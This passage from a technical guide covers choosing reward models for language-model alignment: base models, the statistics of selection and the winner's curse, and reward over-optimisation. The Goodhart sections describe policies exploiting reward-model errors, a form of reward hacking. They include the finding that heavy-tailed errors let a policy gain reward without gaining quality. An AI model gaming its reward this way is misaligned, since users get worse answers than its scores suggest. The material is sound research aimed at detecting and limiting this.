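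That figure comes from a regression fitted to the same 40 base models on which the team then measured the overlap. The team used cross-validation to choose its settings, but refitted it on all 40 models before comparing the rankings. With more than 30 possible inputs and only 40 models, some of the improvement is bound to be luck. The models also come from only ten publishers, and models in the same family resemble each other, so there are fewer than 40 independent cases. The gain on a new base model is probably smaller and could be close to zero. A fair test would leave out one family at a time, fit the regression on the rest and predict the results for the family left out.

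The same doubt applies to a second result. Ahrabian and colleagues estimated how familiar each base model was with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites, using the probabilities it assigned to a million documents. Adding these five estimates as inputs to the prediction reduced its average error from 3.2 points to 1.7, but five extra inputs would reduce the error on the models used for fitting even if they had no predictive value.

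Even if the error is accurately estimated at 3.2 points, it is too large to identify the best model, since the top seven under regression lie within 5 points of each other. It is small enough to rule out the many models that score at least 10 points below the best.

### Training stage and size

A developer also has to choose which version of a base model to use. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression to train reward models from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9. The one built on the Tulu 3 SFT version, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning on example answers, scored 84.2, a relative gain of 15.5%. Later alignment steps lowered the score by 3% to 5%, to 81.6 after preference training and 80.2 after reinforcement learning.

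Malik and colleagues found the same gain but not the loss. On RewardBench 2, their best reward models scored 64.9 from the pretrained model and 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 from the same three later versions. The amount of preference data may explain the difference, since they used 350,000 pairs for these models and the dataset of Ahrabian and colleagues has about 10,000 examples. When Malik and colleagues trained on only one of their two datasets, the later versions did lose 0.7 to 1.5 points. The comparison is also uneven because they ran most of their early experiments on the SFT version, which gave it more chances to score well.

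Larger base models make better reward models but cost much more to train. With the same data, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the RewardBench 2 score from 68.2 to 72.2 for Tulu and from 72.8 to 76.1 for Llama, at about 20 times the training cost. The best 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model beat both 70-billion-parameter models in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise reports marginal gains up to 70 billion parameters for reward models that output only a number, but substantial gains from 7 to 32 billion for those that write out their reasons.

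*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's account of how it trained a family of reasoning models, gives more support for using a large base model. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench, though the difference between 14 and 32 billion is within the margin of error. The team also chose the largest because the smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its quality, and the larger ones handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better. Switching to the newer Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, did not improve the results. It scored 91.7 with its reasoning mode off and 46.4 with it on, compared with 93.2 for its Qwen2.5 predecessor.

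### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models built on different base models can be equally accurate but favour different values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference, even before instruction training.

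To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then persisted. Making them similar took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, but that many pairs did not close the gap between either model and a Qwen-based reward model. Two public reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

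The team measured only very short answers and did not train policies, so the effect on a finished language model is unknown. No accuracy benchmark would reveal the difference, but a developer who cares about it can compare the finalists' scores, without labels, on pairs of equally good answers that reflect different values.

### The gain from an imperfect proxy

Each stage of testing selects on a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose k candidates have a proxy score and a downstream performance with a correlation of r, and both follow a normal distribution. A candidate whose proxy score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations above average downstream. Taking the candidate with the highest proxy score therefore gives

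expected gain = r × m(k)

in standard deviations of downstream performance, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws.

| Candidates | m(k) | Gain at r = 0.87 | Gain at r = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.78 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.18 | 0.93 |

The two correlations come from Malik and colleagues, for best-of-N sampling, and Ma and colleagues, for PPO. The PPO correlation is a rank correlation from six models, so it is only a rough guide. Choosing among a hundred candidates at r = 0.37 gives a smaller gain than choosing among five at r = 0.87.

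Noise in the proxy lowers r. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of S and the measured scores have an error of N, then

r with noise = r without noise × √(S² / (S² + N²))

In the running example, S is 2.9 points. With 100 shared items, N is 2.7 points and r falls by 28%. Increasing the number of items to 1,000 reduces N to 0.9 points and the fall in r to 4%, so adding even more items could recover at most that 4%. In a pool with less spread, where S is 1 point, 1,000 items would still leave r about 24% too low.

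The correlation is also lower among candidates that are already good. If screening shrinks the spread of proxy scores to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The proxy still relates to performance in the same way, but other influences now account for more of the remaining differences in performance. In the top tenth of a normally distributed pool, u is 0.41, and a correlation of 0.87 drops to 0.59.

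Malik and colleagues' results show this effect and, for PPO, a larger drop than it predicts. For the nine strong reward models from the policy's own lineage, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is 0.71, compared with 0.87 for all 113. For PPO, the correlation is 0.88 over those nine and the three trained on reversed preferences. The formula predicts about 0.5 for the nine alone, but the actual correlation is −0.26. With nine models this difference could just about be chance, but it fits better with the plateau that Malik and colleagues describe.

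### More candidates, more items or more policy runs

Suppose the developer has ten reward models, scored on 1,000 shared items, and another $5,000 to spend. That would pay for 1,000 more labels or, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, either 39 more reward models of 8 billion parameters or three policy runs of 768 GPU-hours each.

| Use of the extra $5,000 | Gain for best-of-N (r = 0.87) | Gain for reinforcement learning (r = 0.37) |
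|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 more labels | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 39 more reward models | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Policy runs for the top three | – | 0.92 to 1.18 |

More labels add almost nothing because they do not improve the proxy. Adding candidates helps a good deal, as long as the new ones are as varied as the first ten, which thirty-nine new seeds of a single recipe would not be.

For reinforcement learning, policy runs are the best use of the budget because they measure downstream performance directly. The upper figure assumes that runs have no noise, while the lower one assumes that chance variation between runs is as large as the typical difference between candidates. The lower figure is probably more accurate. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter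 policies and below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* also cites training variance as one reason why the reward model with the best benchmark score may not produce the best policy.

These gains are in standard deviations, which may be small in points. The scores of the policies trained with the nine strong reward models have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so even a gain of 0.92 standard deviations is less than half a point. Policy runs are more valuable for finalists that differ in base model, since a mismatched lineage lowered the policy's score by about 3 to 6 points.

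### A plan for thirty base models

A developer who starts with thirty base models can run the three kinds of test in sequence, each on fewer candidates than the last. The compute estimates below assume that getting any missing benchmark results takes 2 GPU-hours per base model, and that each base model that goes on to training is trained at three learning rates.

| Stage | Candidates | GPU-hours each | Cost |
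|---|---|---|---|
| Screen on benchmark results and size | 30 | 2 | $120 |
| Train reward models | 8 | 192 | $3,072 |
| Label 1,000 shared items | 8 | – | $5,000 |
| Train policies | 3 | 768 | $4,608 |
| Total | | | $12,800 |

Training reward models on all thirty would cost $11,520 instead of $3,072, and a policy run for each would cost another $46,080. The labels are the largest expense in the plan, and the developer can cut their cost by more than half if the eight reward models agree on most items.

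The screen is the weakest part, because the correlation of 0.8 between benchmark and reward-model score will not hold if all thirty models are of similar size. Among the 21 models of 6 billion parameters or more in the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, the standard deviation of the reward-model scores is 4.5 points instead of 8.2, which would lower the correlation to about 0.6. At 0.6, the best of the thirty has roughly a 75% chance of being among the eight that survive, and would have less than a 50% chance if the developer kept only three. Reward models take little compute to train compared with policies, so it makes sense to keep more candidates at this stage.

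The screen also doesn't account for lineage, so if the policy is already fixed, several of the eight places should go to models from its own lineage, whatever their predicted scores. The tokenizer, which divides text into units, is a practical reason to do this as well. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

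The final choice should depend much more on the results of the policy runs than on the reward models' benchmark scores. One of the three runs also produces the policy that the developer will use, so the comparison adds only two runs. A developer who plans to use the reward model for best-of-N sampling can replace the policy runs with a best-of-16 test on stored answers and use the savings to train more reward models.

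### Stopping training runs early

The developer can save more by stopping some runs early. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a multi-fidelity method, which guides the search with rough versions of a test that take fewer resources. For a training run, the rough version is the score of a checkpoint from partway through.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied sequential halving to partial training, so that each round trains the surviving candidates further. The theory differs from that for noisy items. More items bring an average closer to the true score at a known rate, whereas a learning curve approaches its final value at a rate nobody knows. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any candidate's score can still be from its final value after t units of training. Two candidates are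 certain to be in their final order once

γ(t) < half the gap between their final scores

Training all n candidates equally finds the best one if each gets enough training to distinguish the best from its closest rival. Halving gives that much training only to the last few. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to distinguish from the best, the budget that Jamieson and Talwalkar prove sufficient for halving is about 4⌈log₂ n⌉/n times the budget for equal training, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 28% for 100 candidates but 160% for ten, so the proof does not guarantee a saving in a small pool. In their experiments, though, halving typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the usual methods.

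They also point out that no procedure can verify its choice here unless the developer knows how fast the curves settle, because a candidate that looks hopeless might still overtake the others. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) states that halving works only if the curves it cuts off would not have crossed the others later. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, confirms that halving chooses clearly worse models among learners whose curves often cross.

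Early rankings of base models for reward modelling seem prone to change later in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared the ordinary Qwen2.5 72B with WorldPM, a version already trained on 15 million preference pairs. WorldPM led early in training, but the ordinary model caught up and finished ahead, at 95.2 to 94.1. Halving with an early first cut would have dropped the eventual winner. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's lead over Tulu also nearly vanished in the second epoch. Early scores reflect the base model's prior training, and preference training gradually reduces the advantage this gives.

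Early stopping saves more when the models are larger, so it is hardly worth the risk for small reward models but almost necessary for large ones. In the plan for thirty base models, the developer could train all eight on a quarter of the data, drop four and finish the others. This would save 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,150 of the $12,800. With base models of 70 billion parameters, the same rule would save 11,520 GPU-hours, or about $23,000.

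A few precautions reduce the risk:

- Check earlier runs first. *PriorBand* (2023) counts partial training as a reliable guide if the ranking after 10% of the budget has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the final ranking.
- Use a constant learning rate, as Ahrabian and colleagues did, or give all candidates the same schedule. A checkpoint from the middle of a run with a falling learning rate usually looks worse than a short run that ended there.
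- Keep a candidate that is behind but improving faster than the leaders.
- Vary the first cut. *Hyperband*, a 2016 method, repeats halving with different numbers of candidates, so that some of them get long runs from the start. *Hyperband* (2016) also gives a guarantee for finding a candidate in the best 10%, say, rather than the very best, which takes less training when the top few are close.

Stopping policy runs early offers the largest savings but needs the most caution. Early progress depends largely on reward variance, so a developer who stops early would tend to favour a reward model that improves the policy quickly, even if the policy would later learn to exploit it.

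## Why the selected reward model's score is too high

When a developer picks the candidate with the highest measured score, that score on average overestimates how good the candidate is, even if every candidate was tested fairly. The winner came first partly because it is good and partly because the test items happened to suit it, and that luck won't carry over to new items. This upward bias is called the winner's curse.

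### The maximum of unbiased estimates

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, first described the effect in 1971. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the oil. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million.

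Thaler distinguishes an auction winner who loses money from one who earns less than estimated. A developer is usually like the second winner, because the selected reward model may be the right choice even though its score is too high.

The effect doesn't require rival bidders. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that one person who compares several options, using unbiased estimates, and takes the best-looking one should expect to be disappointed. To see why, split each measured score into three parts:

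measured score of candidate i = true score of i + shared error + own error of i

The shared error comes from a batch of items that is unusually hard or easy for everyone, and the own error from items that happen to suit one candidate. Both average zero. The highest measured score can't be lower than the measured score of the truly best candidate, and it is sometimes higher. Therefore

average of the highest measured score ≥ highest true score ≥ average true score of the pick

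If all k candidates have the same true score, and their own errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation N, the bias is

bias = N × m(k)

where m(k) is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws, or 1.54 for ten candidates. When each candidate has its own 1,000 items, N is 1.37 points and the bias is 2.1 points. When all ten share the same 1,000 items, N is √(0.075/1,000), or 0.87 points, and the bias is 1.3 points. The shared error, typically about 1.1 points in either direction, is still part of the winner's score. It doesn't favour any candidate, so it adds noise but no bias.

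### What the bias depends on

For equally good candidates, the bias in percentage points is:

| Candidates | 250 shared items | 1,000 shared items | 4,000 shared items | 1,000 separate items each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Evaluating on four times as many items halves the bias in the selected model's score, and going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it by about 60%. Capen and colleagues described a similar effect of adding competitors in auctions. They wrote that a winner who beat 50 other bidders has more reason to worry than one who beat two or three.

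Correlation between the candidates' errors multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two candidates' errors. In the running example ρ is about 0.6, which accounts for the drop from 2.1 to 1.3 points. For near-identical checkpoints with ρ = 0.9, the bias would be 0.7 points.

Expected disappointment is also smaller when the candidates' true scores differ, because a candidate that is clearly the best doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1 and whose true values are a distance Δ apart. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 at Δ = 1, 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a programming error that had made the original article understate the results (it gave 0.22 at Δ = 1).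 At Δ = 1, the best option already wins 73% of the time, but the disappointment is still almost two thirds of its maximum.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation S. For errors that are independent apart from the shared part, it is

bias = m(k) × N² / √(S² + N²)

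With ten candidates, 1,000 shared items and S = 1 point, the bias is 0.9 points. For candidates A to J, whose true scores are more spread out, direct calculation gives a bias of 0.4 points with shared items and 1.0 with separate items. The bias is therefore largest when candidates are nearly tied, which is also when picking the wrong one loses the least accuracy. The developer in the running example can mostly ignore the bias when choosing a candidate, but not when reporting the winner's accuracy to others.

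### When the bias changes the choice

The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, even if that score is too high, when all candidates' scores are equally noisy and the developer had the same expectations of each candidate before the test (a common prior). A sensible correction then pulls every score towards the pool's average by the same fraction, which leaves the order unchanged.

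The first condition fails when candidates have had different amounts of testing. Suppose the developer tests nine equally good candidates on 2,000 separate items each and the tenth, an expensive judge, on only 100. The judge's score has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the others, so the judge comes first about 37% of the time instead of the 10% expected with equal testing. In a pool with the same average and spread as A to J, the estimated true score is about 73 for a candidate that scores 77.5 on 100 items and about 76 for one that scores 77.0 on 2,000 items. The developer should therefore pick the second candidate, even though its measured score is lower.

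The bias also matters when the winner has to beat a reward model outside the pool. Many developers already use one, the incumbent, and replacing it means training a new policy. If ten challengers are exactly as good as the incumbent, at least one of them will outscore it 10 times out of 11. On 1,000 shared items, the best challenger leads by 1.3 points on average, and by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time.

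Challengers that are worse than the incumbent make the overstatement larger. Hu and Tang consider a single challenger that is worse by one standard error of the comparison. It wins only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 1.9 points on 1,000 shared items.

They also give the lead a single challenger should have before a developer adopts it:

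required lead = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true gain of such challengers, s is the spread of their true gains, and e is the standard error of the comparison. If challengers are on average 1 point worse than the incumbent, with a spread of 1 point, the required lead on 1,000 shared items is about 1.5 points. Accepting any lead above zero is right only if challengers are on average as good as the incumbent.

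### Hidden variants behind a leaderboard claim

When a developer downloads the top reward model from a leaderboard, the publisher's selection may also have inflated its score. The publisher may have scored many versions privately and submitted the best. Yang and Chen cite 2025 research on chatbot leaderboards, which reported that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Arena before one release and then released the best.

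Outsiders know neither the number of hidden versions nor how similar they were, so Yang and Chen turn the problem around. They calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand and still be statistically significant. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every version is exactly as good as the rival. Let m be the observed lead, in units where the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and let G be the luck that all the versions' leads have in common. Then

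P(largest lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

ρ is the correlation between the scores of two versions, and Φ(…) is the chance, given G, that one version's lead stays below m. Raising Φ(…) to the power k gives the chance, given G, that all k leads stay below m. For each value of ρ, the sensitivity curve shows the largest k at which this probability is at most 5%. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the claim holds for up to 17 hidden versions, provided every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56.

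Correcting for hidden versions matters for only three of the 394 leads on the leaderboard Yang and Chen audited, because the other 391 lacked statistical support even without the correction. One of the three was the top model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors. It would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden versions at the correlations they measured in public model families. With 27 versions, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69 for the lead to remain significant, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the calculation's other inputs. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every correction they applied.

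The choice of correlation makes a large difference. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the results of two versions had a correlation of 0.90 over all items pooled, but only 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking. The noise in the ranking score comes mostly from the smaller of its two tests, on which the versions differed more. When Yang and Chen treated the larger test's subjects as the sample instead of its individual questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

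RewardBench 2 also averages domains of very different sizes. Suppose a publisher tried 27 equally good versions of a reward model on it, and each score had a standard error of 1.1 points, with a correlation of 0.56 between the versions' errors. The highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average, compared with the top model's lead of 2.0 points over the runner-up. There is no evidence that the top model's publisher did this, but a developer can't rule it out from the published score. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask publishers for the number of versions they tried and a record showing that they fixed the list of versions before seeing any results.

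### Loops that keep whatever scores better

The sensitivity curve doesn't cover a publisher who makes new versions after seeing the results, as developers routinely do. They revise a judge's instructions after reading its mistakes, test the new wording on the same labelled items and keep it if the score goes up.

Hu and Tang studied an automated version of this loop. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of selection items. They also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items. In the main study, planned in writing beforehand, small Qwen2.5 models sorted questions by type, sorted bank customers' queries and solved school math problems. They ran each combination of model, task and number of selection items eight times.

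The final score on the selection items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference in mathematics.

Most rewrites made the instructions worse. In earlier runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instructions. Starting from good instructions made the reported gains even less reliable. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the reported gains on the two sorting tasks with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

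The winner's curse formula at first predicted the average overstatement well. Over 72 changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the average was 9.1 points and the prediction was 9.0, although the formula was off by several points on single tasks. The scores of later changes were overstated by less than the formula predicts for fresh items, possibly because the current instructions already have a lucky score on the reused items, which a challenger has to beat. This makes the loop less likely to accept a bad change, but it also makes instructions that won by luck harder to replace.

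Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping the best scorer. The rules tested were a statistical test, a threshold based on pilot runs, and a rule that confirmed each winner on the other half of the items.

Existing tools for improving instructions have the same problem. With 16 validation items, the measured gain from a program called GEPA was 18.8 points on the bank queries, but the true gain was 1.2. Reward-model developers usually have far more than 16 items, so their overstatement should be smaller. It can still build up over many rounds on one benchmark, particularly for a judge whose instructions are easy to rewrite.

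### Three gaps between the score and alignment quality

The developer ultimately wants alignment quality, meaning that the trained language model behaves as people want. Three gaps separate the selected reward model's measured score from alignment quality, and evaluating on more items of the same kind closes only one of them.

| Gap | What differs | Do more items of the same kind close it? | What else helps |
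|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling luck | Measured score and true score | Yes | Held-out items |
| Benchmark and use | Accuracy on the benchmark and on the developer's own prompts and answers | No | Items from the planned use |
| Optimisation | Quality of answers before and after the policy learns to score well | No | A better reward model, less optimisation, fresh labels on the policy's new answers |

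Selection also widens the second gap. Suppose each candidate's benchmark accuracy includes a component that doesn't carry over to the developer's prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner's benchmark accuracy would then overstate its usefulness by about 1.2 points in a pool as spread out as A to J, even with unlimited benchmark items. This is another reason to build the items from the planned training prompts.

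The third gap appears after the reward model is chosen. The policy then selects among the answers it could write, and the gap comes from the reward model's scoring errors instead of sampling luck. These errors are fixed for a given answer, so testing the reward model on more items measures them better but doesn't remove them.

Splitting the data doesn't always fix this either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could do better than random placement. A common method, which uses predictive models both to choose the placements and to evaluate them, still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. They also show mathematically that training the two models on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because both can be biased in the same direction.

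A developer would make a similar mistake by training a policy against one reward model and grading the policy with another trained on the other half of the same preference data. Held-out items with correct labels are enough to choose among ten finished candidates, because a plain average over those items is unbiased.

### Optimising a policy against the winner

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Its mildest form, regressional Goodhart, is the winner's curse applied to answers. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality X plus independent noise Z with an average of zero, and both are normally distributed. Then

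expected true quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. In best-of-16 sampling, the chosen answer's score would be 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average, and its quality would be 1.25 above average. Users would get a smaller improvement than the score indicates, but stronger optimisation would still always help.

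In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that this isn't the whole problem. To avoid paying for human labels, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

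best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because it only makes the gains smaller.

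Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. A stronger divergence penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The team warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows how accuracy can hide the danger. A policy writes one of three answers:

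| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from this policy, because the third answer is rare. But the third answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality. Best-of-n sampling raises the average quality from 0.74 to 0.84 with four answers, but the average falls to 0.76 with 16 and to 0.47 with 100.

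### Heavy tails and later findings

The damage also depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it. The policy can do this by assigning a probability of about c/t to an answer with a very large reward t, which raises the average reward by about c. Its divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero as t grows, so a divergence penalty gives no protection against such a policy.

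By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Best-of-n sampling is also safer when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of such rewards, the reward from best-of-n sampling can grow only as a power of log n, which rules out the most severe failure.

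Even light-tailed errors can do harm if they are larger for wrong answers than for right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses right answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

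n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Two reward models can both score right answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average but differ in the spread of their scores. If the first has a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer, and the second has 0.8 for right answers and 1.17 for wrong ones, both rank 76% of pairs correctly, the same as candidate A. But the second model's top wrong answer catches up with its top right answer at about 39 answers, which never happens with the first model. No number of ordinary accuracy items would tell the two apart. The developer would have to look at the spread of the scores, or run the best-of-n test at the planned n.

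More preference labels for training do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their results suggest that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

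√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Taken literally, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Letting the policy drift further than log M brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule for actual policy training.

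### A safety threshold passed by luck

Sampling luck matters most when a score has to meet a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer requires a safety score of at least 90%, and all ten candidates have a true safety score of 88%, so none should pass. The developer tests them on the 450 safety prompts of RewardBench 2, where a candidate needs 405 correct rankings to pass. The standard error is 1.5 points, so each candidate has about an 11% chance of passing.

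If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten reward models passes is about 68%. With shared prompts and an error correlation of 0.6, it is about 38%. If only one passes, it is selected whatever its accuracy. The developer then trains a policy with a reward model that prefers the wrong answer on 12% of safety items, while believing the figure is below 10%.

Replacing failed candidates with new checkpoints makes this worse. If each new checkpoint also has a true score of 88% and is tested on 450 fresh prompts, the developer will need about nine attempts on average to find one that passes.

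Using the 2,340 safety items and the 91.9% pass mark worked out earlier for ten candidates would prevent this almost entirely, because a candidate with a true score of 88% would pass only if its measured score were more than five standard errors too high. With only 450 prompts, the same protection requires a pass mark of about 94.4%, or 425 correct rankings. A candidate with a true score of 95% would then fail about a quarter of the time.

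Even if the selected reward model deserved to pass, that result applies only to the stored answers. After training a policy against this reward model, the developer still has to check the policy's own answers to safety prompts, because training may have moved the policy towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores as safe.

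## Estimating the selected model's true score

The simplest way to get an unbiased score for the selected model is to test it again on items that weren't used to select it. A developer without such items can correct the score using the selection data alone, but this requires more assumptions.

| Remedy | New labels | Main assumption | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Yes | Nobody used these items to choose or improve a candidate | Unbiased score and a valid interval |
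| Shrinkage | No | True scores follow an assumed distribution | Less biased score |
| Simultaneous intervals | No | The count includes every candidate tried | Valid interval but no corrected score |
| Inference on winners | No | Errors are close to normal and their correlations are known | Corrected score and a valid interval |
| Bootstrap correction | No | Items are independent | Less biased score |

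The methods that need no new labels do need a label on every selection item, not only on the disagreements.

### Held-out items

If the held-out items come from the same source as the selection items and share no prompts with them, the winner's average on the held-out items is an unbiased estimate of its true score. This holds however the developer chose the winner, whether by highest score or as the cheapest candidate on a shortlist. The usual interval then applies. For a true score of 76%, an interval of ±3 points requires about 780 items, and ±2 points requires about 1,750.

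If the stock of labelled items is fixed, every held-out item is one fewer for selection. With 2,200 shared items in the running example, the trade-off is:

| Items for selection | Items held out | Guaranteed tolerance (95%) | Average loss from the choice | 95% interval for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 0 | 2.0 points | 0.12 points | – |
| 1,700 | 500 | 2.3 points | 0.16 points | ±3.7 points |
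| 1,100 | 1,100 | 2.8 points | 0.24 points | ±2.5 points |
| 700 | 1,500 | 3.5 points | 0.35 points | ±2.2 points |

Splitting the items in half therefore lowers the winner's average true score by only 0.12 points. The loss can be much larger when the options are hard to tell apart. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated choosing the best of 13 job-training sites. An even split reduced the average benefit of the selected site by more than a quarter.

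A developer who is still buying labels can avoid the trade-off. Out of 2,200 selection items, labelling only those on which the candidates disagree costs about $4,400, and fully labelling 1,100 held-out items costs $5,500. The total of about $9,900 is less than the $11,000 needed to label every selection item, and the selection keeps its full guarantee. The developer has to run only the selected model on the held-out items.

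An unbiased score can be less accurate than a biased one. In the running example, the winner's uncorrected score on all 2,200 items is typically off by 0.9 points, of which only about 0.2 is bias, while its unbiased score on 1,100 held-out items is typically off by 1.3. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated experiments. No method performed best in every setting, and the uncorrected score did best when one option was well ahead. Held-out items are most useful when the bias could be large or the developer can't tell how large it is, as after many rounds of tuning.

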